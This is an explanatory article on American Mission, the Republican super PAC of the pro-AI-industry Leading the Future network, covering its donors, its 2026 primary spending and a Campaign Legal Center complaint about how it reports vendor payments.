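# American Mission: the Republican super PAC of the Leading the Future network

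## How American Mission was founded and who pays for it

American Mission is a super PAC (a type of US political committee) that supports Republican candidates for Congress who favour light and nationally uniform regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). It registered on 20 August 2025 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law. Almost all its money comes from its parent super PAC, Leading the Future. The network's main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

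### Super PACs and independent expenditures

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It pays for independent expenditures, which are advertisements, text messages and other appeals that urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate and are made without any campaign's involvement. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent election spending by corporations in *Citizens United v. FEC* and a federal appeals court soon afterwards removed the limits on gifts to groups that spend only in this way. In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual may give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election and a super PAC any amount. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on money in politics, says in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that corporations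 and very rich individuals have been a major and growing source of election money since *Citizens United*.

Super PACs must report their donors and payments to the FEC at regular intervals. They must also report any sizeable independent expenditure within one or two days, in a 24/48-hour report. A typical one, filed by American Mission (2026) on 10 June 2026, records $101,980.44 for media placement and text messages and $118,636.11 for media placement and production. Both payments went to Summit Ridge Media Group and concerned Kevin Hern, a candidate in Oklahoma. Nonprofits organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code need not publish their donors, which is why critics call their spending "dark money". Leading the Future has such an affiliate, Build American AI.

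### Why AI investors wanted federal preemption

The network's central demand is federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, set a single standard that no state may exceed, or set no national rule and only bar states from regulating. The House of Representatives chose something close to the last option in May 2025, when it passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July, and Leading the Future registered with the FEC six weeks later.

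Investors have a commercial reason to oppose differing state AI rules. A company that offers one AI model across the country must either meet the strictest state's rules everywhere or maintain different versions, and that burden is heaviest for the young companies in which venture firms hold stakes. In public, the network has put more emphasis on jobs and China. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that its leaders present rapid development and light regulation as crucial to economic security and the race with China.

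Opponents reply that states wrote many of the existing AI rules, so preemption would remove protections before Congress had provided any. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of the network's money, describes the goal as a federal framework that would override stronger state rules on issues such as consumer protection and liability. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the national law would contain. The network has described that law in terms vague enough for nearly any AI bill's sponsor to use. In April 2026 its leaders told Axios that they wanted a framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities".

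Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Leading the Future picked its first political target in November 2025. It chose Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who was running for Congress. Bores had co-written a state bill to regulate AI, the kind of law that federal preemption could override.

### The launch and the Fairshake model

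Leading the Future registered on 15 August 2025 and went public later that month. Fortune (2025) reported on 26 August that the network was putting $100 million towards politicians friendly to AI, through campaign donations and digital advertising, and that it would back both Democrats and Republicans. Its position on regulation would match that of David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who favoured regulating the industry very little. The launch followed talks between Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

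The founders had a recent model in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Lehane had helped to launch. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu puts Fairshake's spending in the 2024 elections at $200 million, on candidates of both parties who supported the industry. In July 2025, Congress passed the first major federal cryptocurrency law, which covers digital tokens called stablecoins. It is hard to establish how much Fairshake's spending contributed to the law, since the industry was also lobbying heavily and the new president supported it. But an investor in another young industry facing its own fight over regulation could easily take the law as proof that Fairshake's approach worked.

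Leading the Future took both its method and one of its two leaders from Fairshake. Josh Vlasto had been Fairshake's chief spokesman, and before that was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, is a Republican who founded the digital campaign firm Targeted Victory and worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign.

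Leading the Future also took its division by party from Fairshake, which collects money centrally and spends much of it through two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats. Leading the Future set up American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. In the FEC (2026) totals for 2025, neither Fairshake nor Leading the Future made any independent expenditures, while all four affiliates did. Fairshake had $191.0 million in the bank at the end of December, compared with Leading the Future's $39.3 million.

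Separate committees are useful in primaries, which decide the result in the many congressional districts that are safe for one party. A Republican primary voter may distrust an advertisement from a group that also helps Democrats. Federal law requires an advertisement to name the committee that paid for it, so the voter sees the name American Mission, a committee that has been involved only in Republican races. The network as a whole can still work for a supportive majority in Congress whichever party wins.

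The network set up American Mission early on. Its FEC number is C00916692, and its treasurer, Britney Gonzalez, is also the treasurer of Leading the Future. Both committees list addresses in Henderson, Nevada. American Mission's stated aim is to support Republicans who share the network's approach to AI and oppose those who do not. Think Big seems to have followed American Mission by about two months, since its report for 2025 starts on 15 October. Late in the 2026 campaign, the network added another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. It had made $2.51 million in independent expenditures by 1 December 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

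### The quarrel with the White House

Supporting both parties caused trouble with an administration that agreed with the network on policy. On 24 October 2025 NBC News, in *'Slap in the face'*, reported that the White House was annoyed with Leading the Future, which had started up without consulting it. The White House objected to Vlasto's background and to the prospect that the money would help Democrats win back seats in Congress. A person familiar with President Trump's thinking found it "inexplicable" that any company would fund a midterm effort under a former Schumer aide. *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* quotes this person at more length. A White House official advised donors to "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". Neither speaker was named, so it is uncertain how far the threat reflected the president's view. The threat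 was odd because Andreessen and Brockman were also among Trump's large backers.

The network said it would support candidates of either party who wanted a national framework for AI, and it kept to that. On 15 December, seven weeks after the NBC report, Leading the Future sent $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big.

Trump's allies ended up with their own group, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit called Innovation Council. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* describes it as the expected solution to the problem of Leading the Future's support for Democrats. Sacks backed it, and by April 2026 it was planning to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Republicans thus had another pro-industry group with money to support them, one closer to the president than American Mission.

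### From the donors to American Mission

Two filings show when almost every movement of money took place. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers the period from its registration to 31 December 2025, and a second *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers January to March 2026. For the following quarter, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports the transfers listed in Leading the Future's next filing. American Mission's only known gift from outside the network came from Lonsdale Enterprises, a company of the investor and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. NOTUS reported the gift, citing American Mission's year-end filing.

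| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 |
| 15 December 2025 | Leading the Future | American Mission | $5,000,000 |
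| By 31 December 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 |
| 24 February 2026 | Leading the Future | American Mission | $5,000,000 |
| April to June 2026 | Leading the Future | American Mission | $10,000,000 |

The Andreessen Horowitz entries are easy to count twice. Leading the Future lists each $25 million payment under the firm's management company, then lists $12.5 million under each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with the note "partnership attribution". The founders' entries are their shares of the firm's payment, not additional gifts. The filing's total confirms this, because the $50.1 million in contributions for 2025 is the sum of the firm's $25 million, the Brockmans' $25 million and $100,000 from Perplexity, an AI search company.

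By the end of March 2026, the firm had supplied $50 million, or two thirds, of the $75.1 million that Leading the Future had received from donors. The Brockmans had given nearly all the rest. OpenAI is not listed among the donors. Greg Brockman gave as an individual, and the form lists his position at the company, as the law requires.

By 30 June 2026, American Mission had received $20 million from its parent, Leading the Future, and $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, so nearly 99% of its money came through the parent. Because Leading the Future pools its donors' money, no one can trace a particular dollar in American Mission's account to Andreessen Horowitz or to the Brockmans. The best available guide is each donor's share of the parent's funds. Think Big received the same three transfers as American Mission, so the parent treated the parties equally, at least in its funding of these two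 committees. Leading the Future also sent $3 million on 4 March 2026 to American Mission Florida, a separate committee for state elections.

Leading the Future took in little new money in the spring. It began April with $51.1 million, transferred $20 million to the two affiliates and ended June with $31.5 million, so its other receipts, including interest, exceeded its other spending by only about $400,000.

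### Why the published totals disagree

Published fundraising figures for the network are much larger than the filings support. The figure given at launch was $100 million, but Leading the Future had received only half of that from donors by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. A month later, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) put the whole network's total at over $125 million.

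Neither of the last two sums is a total of FEC receipts. The disclosed outside gifts come to just under $76 million: the parent's $75.1 million, the Lonsdale gift, and $500,000 that the investor Ronald Conway gave Think Big. That leaves more than $64 million of the announced $140 million without a named donor in the federal filings. Some of it is presumably unpaid pledges, since a network may announce a pledge immediately, while a committee reports money only when it arrives. Some may have gone to Build American AI, which can keep its donors private. The division between the two is not public, but it has limited bearing on American Mission, which could spend only what had reached its own account.

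Campaign Legal Center's later figure of over $180 million includes gifts from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that has funded Public First, the rival network that favours AI safeguards. The figure is therefore not a total for Leading the Future alone.

Citation Needed lists American Mission as having "raised" $250,000 and spent $16.3 million. The $250,000 matches the Lonsdale gift alone. A tracker that totals a whole network has good reason to leave out transfers between its committees, because including them would count the same money twice. The FEC's table for 2025 does include transfers, and lists American Mission's receipts as $5.25 million, $5 million of it from the parent. Citation Needed may have left out the parent's transfer to American Mission but counted its transfer to Think Big. It lists Think Big as having raised $5.5 million, exactly what that committee received in 2025 with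 the parent's $5 million included. If so, Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million for the network is about $5 million too high.

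## Whom it backed in the 2026 congressional primaries

American Mission made its first independent expenditure on 12 December 2025, spending $235,000 on Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) totals the network's primary spending on each candidate up to late October 2026 from FEC records. Its figures for 21 Republicans add up to about $10.2 million. Texas, Georgia and several other states hold a primary runoff between the two leading candidates if nobody wins a majority.

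### Texas, North Carolina and a special election in Georgia

Gober, once the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, ran for the seat of Michael McCaul, a retiring congressman. Transformer lists four payments supporting him, of $235,000 and $8,525 in December and $354,025 and $150,000 in January. The total, $747,550, matches Sledge's figure. Anyone checking this against the FEC forms has to add the payments by hand, because the running total on a 24/48-hour report covers only one calendar year. The January reports alone would show $504,025 and leave out the $243,525 spent in December.

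The Texas Tribune, using data from the media-tracking firm AdImpact, reported that American Mission accounted for nearly half of all ad spending on Gober's behalf in the primary. AdImpact put the cost of airing American Mission's ad at about $372,000, half of what the committee reported to the FEC. AdImpact covers television, radio and digital platforms, so text messages and production may explain some of the gap. The filings list one payee, Summit Ridge Media Group, for all of the spending, so they are little help in explaining the difference.

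American Mission also spent $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, who was running for another open Texas seat. She and Gober both won their nominations on 3 March.

American Mission spent money on the other two Texans after the first round of voting. Transformer dates both payments for Jace Yarbrough, $129,367 in all, to 4 March, the day after the primary. Yarbrough had finished first, and the runner-up then withdrew from the runoff. Tom Sell took 40% of the vote in the first round, more than double any rival's share, and American Mission then spent $578,986 on the runoff. Sell won it by 66% to 34%, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned online tracker.

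Fox News reported in April that the network had spent $1.4 million on these four candidates, but the FEC entries add up to $1.97 million. Fox's figure matches the total for Gober, Steinmann and Yarbrough alone, so it probably leaves out the money for Sell's runoff.

In North Carolina, American Mission spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout three weeks before she won a crowded primary. She had been the Republican nominee for the same seat in 2024. In Georgia, the network pledged $500,000 on 11 March for Clay Fuller, who had reached the runoff in a special election for a House seat. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) for the last of three payments puts its total spending on him at $686,580, over a third more than the pledge.

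### The April announcement and the Senate races

On 7 April the network announced $1.5 million for three more House candidates: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. American Mission eventually reported spending about $1.65 million on the three races, divided unevenly, with $960,000 for Kingston and only $103,000 for McGowan.

The sources disagree about how much American Mission spent on Flint. In late May, the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* raised its figure from $590,000 to $877,000. After the November election, Stan (2026) reported $590,428 in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge's count matches that. The higher figure is probably an error in the tracker.

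American Mission began spending on Senate races in the spring, and spent about $3.1 million of its total on seven Senate candidates. The largest amount, $676,000, was for Andy Barr in Kentucky and included $363,000 for printing and postage. Barr, whom Trump had endorsed, beat Daniel Cameron by 64% to 28%. In South Carolina, Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists a $374,286 expenditure by the committee on 1 June supporting Senator Lindsey Graham in the Republican primary.

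American Mission started spending on Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Barry Moore in Alabama when both were already in runoffs. It reported $330,085 for Moore's runoff. Citation Needed lists two much larger media purchases for Moore, of about $1 million each, by Defend American Jobs, the Republican affiliate of the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake.

Super PACs on both sides of the argument over AI backed Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. Public First's Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, spent $808,000 on Hern in May, and American Mission spent $220,617 in June. American Mission spent another $252,901 on 2 July, which Citation Needed labels as general-election spending, suggesting that Hern had already won the nomination. American Mission's $286,000 for Kurt Alme, a Senate candidate in Montana, appeared in filings in mid-June, after the state's primary on 2 June. Sledge's figures count the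 Alme spending and the July spending on Hern as primary spending. Without them, the total for the primaries falls from $10.2 million to about $9.6 million.

The last of the Senate candidates American Mission backed was Harriet Hageman in Wyoming. In July it reported spending $48,951.63 on text messages and $7,500 on production, and a day later it reported another $276,802.78 for media placement.

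The table lists all 21 candidates, roughly in the order American Mission began spending on them. Amounts ending in three zeros are rounded, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Candidate | Office | Spending in support | Trump's endorsement | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | House, Texas 10th | $747,550 | — | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout | House, North Carolina 1st | $509,067 | — | Won |
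| Jessica Steinmann | House, Texas 8th | $511,025 | — | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough | House, Texas 32nd | $129,367 | — | Won; runner-up withdrew |
| Tom Sell | House, Texas 19th | $578,986 | — | Won runoff |
| Clay Fuller | House, Georgia 14th (special) | $686,580 | — | Reached runoff |
| Jim Kingston | House, Georgia 1st | $960,000 | None by 7 April | Won |
| Aaron Flint | House, Montana 1st | $590,428 | Yes | — |
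| Chris McGowan | House, Iowa 4th | $103,000 | Yes | — |
| Houston Gaines | House, Georgia 10th | $281,000 | Yes | Won |
| Andy Barr | Senate, Kentucky | $676,000 | Yes | Won |
| Jay Obernolte | House, California 23rd | $259,000 | — | — |
| Lindsey Graham | Senate, South Carolina | $374,286 | — | — |
| Kevin Hern | Senate, Oklahoma | $473,518 | — | Apparently won |
| Barry Moore | Senate, Alabama | $330,085 | — | Reached runoff |
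| Amanda McKinney | House, Washington 4th | $779,000 | — | — |
| Julia Letlow | Senate, Louisiana | $667,000 | — | Reached runoff |
| Kurt Alme | Senate, Montana | $286,000 | — | Apparently won |
| Jay Feely | House, Arizona 1st | $616,448 | — | — |
| Harriet Hageman | Senate, Wyoming | $333,254 | — | — |
| Johnny Garrett | House, Tennessee | $287,000 | — | — |

For 11 of the 21 candidates, Sledge's figures match the itemised payments in the FEC data to within $1,000. Most of the other figures agree with rounded totals in the trackers.

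### Whether American Mission attacked anyone

American Mission reported no spending against any candidate in the 2026 congressional primaries, though both critics and supporters tend to describe it as a group that supports its allies and opposes its adversaries. Its profile on Citation Needed, for instance, describes it as spending to support pro-AI Republicans "and oppose those who favor stronger oversight of the industry", which matches the committee's stated aim.

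All of American Mission's payments in Transformer's list from December to March, and in Citation Needed's lists for late May to early July, are marked as supporting a candidate. The trackers copy this label from the 24/48-hour reports, which mark every payment as supporting or opposing a candidate. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, the whole Leading the Future network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and nothing opposing them as of early July.

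Sledge's figures extend the finding to the end of the primaries. They show only support for Republicans. The sums for individual candidates of both parties add up almost exactly to the $27.38 million that the network spent in primaries, so the list is unlikely to be missing an attack. The evidence for the general election is thinner. All the spending that news reports attribute to American Mission by name supported candidates, but only a check of every entry up to 3 November could rule out a late attack on a Democrat.

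The network ran one large attack, through its Democratic arm, Think Big. On 10 December 2025, two days before American Mission's first payment for Gober, Think Big began spending against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had co-written a state AI bill. It had spent more than $8.1 million by the June primary, over ten times what American Mission spent on Gober. Bores finished second, but the result was mixed for the network because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

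Supporting one candidate in a two-way race can have the same effect as attacking the other, but there is no known case of American Mission helping a candidate beat a supporter of AI regulation. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* names two of the beaten rivals, Cameron in Kentucky and a Texan named Enriquez, but gives no position on AI for either. American Mission and Defending Our Values did not back opposing candidates in any race that the tracker had recorded by 22 June. The only race they shared was Oklahoma's, where both supported Hern. The only attack on a Republican by either network in that period was the $98,000 that Defending Our Values spent against Briscoe Cain in a Texas runoff.

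American Mission may have had little reason to attack. Many of its candidates were running for open seats, with no incumbent to punish for votes on AI. An attack on a Republican would also have risked another quarrel with the White House. The network has not confirmed either explanation.

### What the advertisements told voters

Little of American Mission's advertising concerned AI. The Texas Tribune describes an ad that called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and promoted him as a pro-Trump conservative with the skill to win fights. The closest it came to AI was a reference to his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". A television ad for Steinmann promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and lower the cost of living.

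The Gober and Steinmann ads did not mention the candidates' views on AI, but Steinmann and Yarbrough stated theirs publicly. The AI section of Steinmann's website called for fewer regulations so that the United States could stay ahead of China. Yarbrough told the Tribune that winning the AI race was critical and that domestic energy production was the way to do it.

Bellingcat, an investigative group that works mainly from public online material, examined this advertising across the country. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for or against midterm candidates. The examples come from Google's public archive of political ads and cover 1 January to 23 October 2026. Koltai found that the ads often did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune also reported that most ads by AI super PACs did not mention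 it.

Koltai also compared ads that the same donors had funded for different audiences. American Mission praised Gober as a MAGA warrior, while Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as someone who had "fought back against MAGA". Public First's super PACs, on the other side from the industry, divided their messages by party in the same way. Besides online video, American Mission paid for television, mail and text messages, which may have had different content.

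Polls offer an obvious reason for American Mission's silence about AI. Common Dreams' *ai money watch* cites a Heatmap News survey in which Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%. It also includes the argument that super PACs for unpopular industries avoid naming their real interest and attack their enemies on unrelated issues. American Mission fits the first part of that argument well but not the second, because it ran no attacks in the primaries. Given that silence, Gober's win shows that Republicans in the district were willing to nominate a candidate the AI industry supported, but it is no evidence that they wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

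### How much the money mattered

The network has treated its results as proof that its approach works. When its co-leader Zac Moffatt announced the money for Kingston, Flint and McGowan, he credited "our recent success across other primaries" with allowing the network to expand. Its winning run continued with Barr, Kingston and Gaines on 19 May and Sell a week later.

Several of these candidates would probably have won without American Mission's help. Barr and Gaines had Trump's endorsement, which carries great weight in a Republican primary. Sell and Yarbrough had led their first rounds before American Mission spent anything on them, and Yarbrough did not have to face a runoff. Hern was a strong favourite, and Defending Our Values spent more to support him than American Mission did.

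American Mission's spending is more likely to have affected the results for Gober and Kingston. It paid for a large part of the advertising for Gober in an open race. It spent more on Kingston than on anyone else, at a time when Trump had not endorsed anyone in the district, and Kingston won without a runoff. But Kingston's name was already familiar because his father had held the same seat in Congress for two decades. No one can say how many votes the spending changed in either race without polls from before and after the advertising, or a similar race that American Mission stayed out of.

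In *Election results*, White counted the primaries for 88 seats in which cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had spent money. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80, failed in four and had mixed results in four. Their record is weaker when measured in dollars, because 28% of the $133.8 million they spent was on the losing side. A group that spends modest sums on likely winners will do well on a count of seats, whether or not it sways voters. White's figures also combine both industries and both AI networks, so they don't show how American Mission did on its own.

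Changing the result may not have been the main purpose of the spending. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the AI super PACs were supporting candidates who already agreed with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." He added that new members may have little influence over what Congress does. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute at New York University, described a broader effect, in which candidates notice who spends on their behalf and other politicians may fear angering an industry that is likely to spend again. By that reasoning, even $103,000 for a candidate like McGowan could be worthwhile if it won no votes. But the fear would have to come mostly from the campaign against Bores, since American Mission had not shown Republicans in the primaries what happens to those who oppose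 it.

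## The complaint that its filings hide who is paid

Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed with the FEC on 5 May, alleges that American Mission and Think Big are illegally hiding the firms that make and place their advertisements. American Mission sends nearly all its money to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big sends nearly all its money to Lantern Production Consultants. Campaign Legal Center believes that both companies exist only to pass the money on to other firms, which the filings never name.

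### Two companies formed on the same day

Summit Ridge and Lantern both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, ten weeks after American Mission registered with the FEC and six weeks before the committee's first independent expenditure. Summit Ridge's address is a mail centre in Reno, Nevada, and Lantern's is a mailbox rental shop in nearby Sparks. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company, and no trace of them outside campaign finance and company records. No other federal committee had reported paying Summit Ridge, whose only other known client was the network's state committee, American Mission Florida.

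An appendix to the complaint lists 21 payments from American Mission to Summit Ridge between December and late April. They cover television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website work and a $2,500 bank fee.

| By late April 2026 | American Mission | Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| Company paid | Summit Ridge | Lantern |
| Committee's total spending | $4,366,188 | $6,715,802 |
| Independent expenditures paid to the company | $4,123,003 | $4,988,061 |
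| Overhead paid to the company | $29,879 | $1,511,386 |
| All payments to the company | $4,152,882 | $6,499,447 |
| Company's share of total spending | 95.1% | 96.8% |

The complaint's opening summary gives Summit Ridge's share as 94.4% and pairs that percentage with the sum of $4,152,882. But 94.4% is the share for independent expenditures alone, and adding the overhead raises it to 95.1%. The error slightly understates Campaign Legal Center's case and does not affect the argument.

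### The rules on naming subcontractors

Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. The law does not say what a committee must report when the firm it pays hires other firms. This is routine in advertising, where an agency may keep a commission and spend the rest on airtime and production.

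In 1983, Walter Mondale's presidential campaign asked the FEC whether it could report its payments to Consultants '84, a media firm it planned to hire, without listing the firm's own payments to others. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 1983-25* (1983) allowed this, as long as the campaign adequately described the purpose of each payment.

The FEC called it significant that Consultants '84 was a separate corporation, that its principals held no staff position in the campaign, and that the two sides were negotiating at arm's length, as independent parties each looking after its own interests. It also called it significant that the contract did not demand the firm's "full efforts" and that the firm expected to have other political and business clients. Campaign Legal Center treats these facts as three tests: separate identity, arm's-length dealing and other clients. It argues that if a vendor fails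 them, the committee must name the subcontractors too.

The FEC has enforced the rule in a few later cases. Steve Stockman's congressional campaign in Texas paid a consultancy called Political Won Stop, which used the money to pay other vendors. The consultancy worked out of the campaign's headquarters, and one of its two principals was a campaign official. The FEC found probable cause to believe the campaign had broken the law, and the case was settled in 1998.

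Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, hired a phone-bank firm with links to the white supremacist David Duke. Jenkins paid the firm through his media agency to keep its name out of his reports. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay Kent Sorenson, an Iowa state senator, because it believed state ethics rules barred him from taking the money. Both campaigns settled with the FEC.

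Stockman's case helps Campaign Legal Center most, because it depended on how close the vendor was to the campaign. The other two cases are harder to apply to American Mission, because in each the FEC knew who had received the hidden money and that the recipient had done no work for the vendor. Campaign Legal Center has not identified anyone paid through Summit Ridge.

### How Summit Ridge fares under the three tests

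Summit Ridge is a separate legal entity, but it is unclear who runs it. Public records do not name its officers or employees, so nobody has shown that it shares personnel with American Mission, the kind of overlap the FEC showed in Stockman's case. Campaign Legal Center infers a connection from what Summit Ridge and Lantern have in common. The shared registration date is good evidence that the same people set up both companies. Since every known client belongs to one network, it is reasonable to suspect that those people do too. The mail-centre address is much weaker evidence, because American Mission's own address in Henderson is also a private mailbox.

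No contract between American Mission and Summit Ridge is public, so there is little direct evidence about whether they dealt at arm's length. Campaign Legal Center reasons that the two could not have bargained impartially because they began at about the same time and depend so heavily on each other. But a firm with one large customer can still negotiate over price. The argument is convincing only if the network did create Summit Ridge.

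The evidence is strongest on whether Summit Ridge has other clients. Six months after it was formed, it had no known client outside the network and no website to attract one. But campaign finance records would not show whether it has business clients or whether its contract with American Mission prevents it from taking other work.

Campaign Legal Center also argues that a single new firm would be unlikely to provide such a wide range of services. This argument applies more to Lantern, which was paid for polling, research and direct mail, among other services. The payments listed for Summit Ridge include no polling or research, and more than 99% of the money was for advertising and text messages, which one agency could plausibly handle.

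A media agency does not normally sell banking services, so the bank fee looks like a cost that Summit Ridge passed on. Three of its payments, for $8,525, $354,025 and $511,025, look like round sums with $25 added, and Think Big's list includes a separate $25 "payment processing fee" to Lantern. Summit Ridge may have been forwarding other firms' invoices and adding the cost of a bank transfer. This is a guess, and ordinary agencies also pass on costs.

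### The case for dismissing the complaint

American Mission is likely to draw its defence from an earlier FEC case, MUR 7784 (MUR stands for "matter under review"). In July 2020 Campaign Legal Center accused Donald Trump's re-election campaign and a joint fundraising committee of hiding payments through two companies, American Made Media Consultants and Parscale Strategy. The FEC's lawyers recommended finding "reason to believe" that the committees had broken the law, the threshold for an investigation. The FEC's *MUR #7784* records that the commissioners split 3–3 on that recommendation in 2022 and then voted 4–2 to close the file.

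Dickerson, Cooksey and Trainor, the three Republican commissioners, explained their votes in their *Statement of Reasons*. They held that a committee has to report whom its vendor pays only when the vendor is "merely a conduit", passing money to someone who has no part in the vendor's own work, as in the Jenkins and Bachmann cases. They read the Mondale opinion as approving one particular arrangement, not as setting minimum requirements for every other committee. They also cited 2013 FEC guidance on naming the final recipients of payments, which expressly excludes vendors that buy goods and services for a committee from subcontractors.

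The three commissioners also pointed to past practice. Ronald Reagan's 1984 campaign bought advertising through the Tuesday Team, an in-house company that had two clients and existed only for that campaign. The FEC audited the campaign and found no fault with the arrangement. Summit Ridge also had two known clients, so the comparison helps American Mission.

Heavy reliance on one vendor is common. The ethics watchdog CREW reports in *FEC should close campaign expenditure transparency loopholes* that more than 570 campaigns sent over half their spending to a single vendor in the 2020 cycle, which it regards as a reason to tighten the rules. Campaign Legal Center itself petitioned the FEC in 2021 for a broader rule on subcontractors, and the three commissioners took this as a sign that the law did not yet require such reporting. Campaign Legal Center replies that it wanted the new rule for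 situations the existing one did not cover.

Under the Republicans' standard, the case would probably depend on what Summit Ridge does. If it chooses the stations, hires the producers and manages their work, American Mission has reported enough, even if people in the network own Summit Ridge. If it only pays the bills of firms that American Mission itself hired, American Mission should have named those firms. In the Trump case, American Made Media Consultants gave the FEC its contract and a declaration from its president to show that it managed its subcontractors, but no comparable evidence about Summit Ridge is public.

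The courts have not settled which reading of the law is right. The three Republicans had also described their votes as prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom to decide which cases are worth pursuing, which courts generally do not review. Weintraub (2022), a Democratic commissioner, objected in *Supplemental Statement of Reasons* that a motion to dismiss the case on that ground had failed. She added that her colleagues' reasons were really judgements about law and fact, which courts should be able to review. The complaint concerned $781.6 million, which she called the largest potential violation in the FEC's history.

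Campaign Legal Center sued over the dismissal, and FEC records show that a federal appeals court ruled against it on 5 January 2024. The 2026 complaint still describes the litigation as ongoing. In October 2024 the full appeals court agreed to rehear a related case, *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC*, and FEC records show that the court threw out an earlier ruling in the agency's favour.

Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), an online summary of Sledge's October analysis. The network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

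### Why the FEC has not acted

The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, a year before Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint, and later shrank to two members, both Democrats. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the commission kept processing campaign finance reports but could take no real action against suspected violations.

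FEC staff normally notify those accused in a complaint and invite them to reply in writing, as they did in the Trump case (FEC, 2020). Federal law keeps the file confidential until the FEC closes the case, so any reply from American Mission would not yet be public.

Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. A Senate committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*), and the full Senate was due to vote on 7 December. Their confirmation would restore the quorum, but the FEC could then investigate American Mission only if all four commissioners agreed. Shana Broussard, one of the two Democrats, joined Weintraub in 2022 in calling the Republicans' reasoning in the Trump case contrary to law. If either new member takes the earlier Republicans' view, the complaint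 is unlikely to lead to an investigation.

The complaint may also have to wait. The FEC has a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, and roughly a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. American Mission's first payment to Summit Ridge will not reach that limit until December 2030, so the FEC has a reason to deal with older cases first.

Campaign Legal Center could instead sue the FEC, which the law allows if the agency has not acted on a complaint within 120 days. That period ended in early September. Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026) describes how Giffords, a gun-safety group, won such a case and gained the right to sue affiliates of the National Rifle Association directly. This route can be slow. Giffords sued in 2019, and an appeals court was still considering a challenge to the judgment in September 2026.

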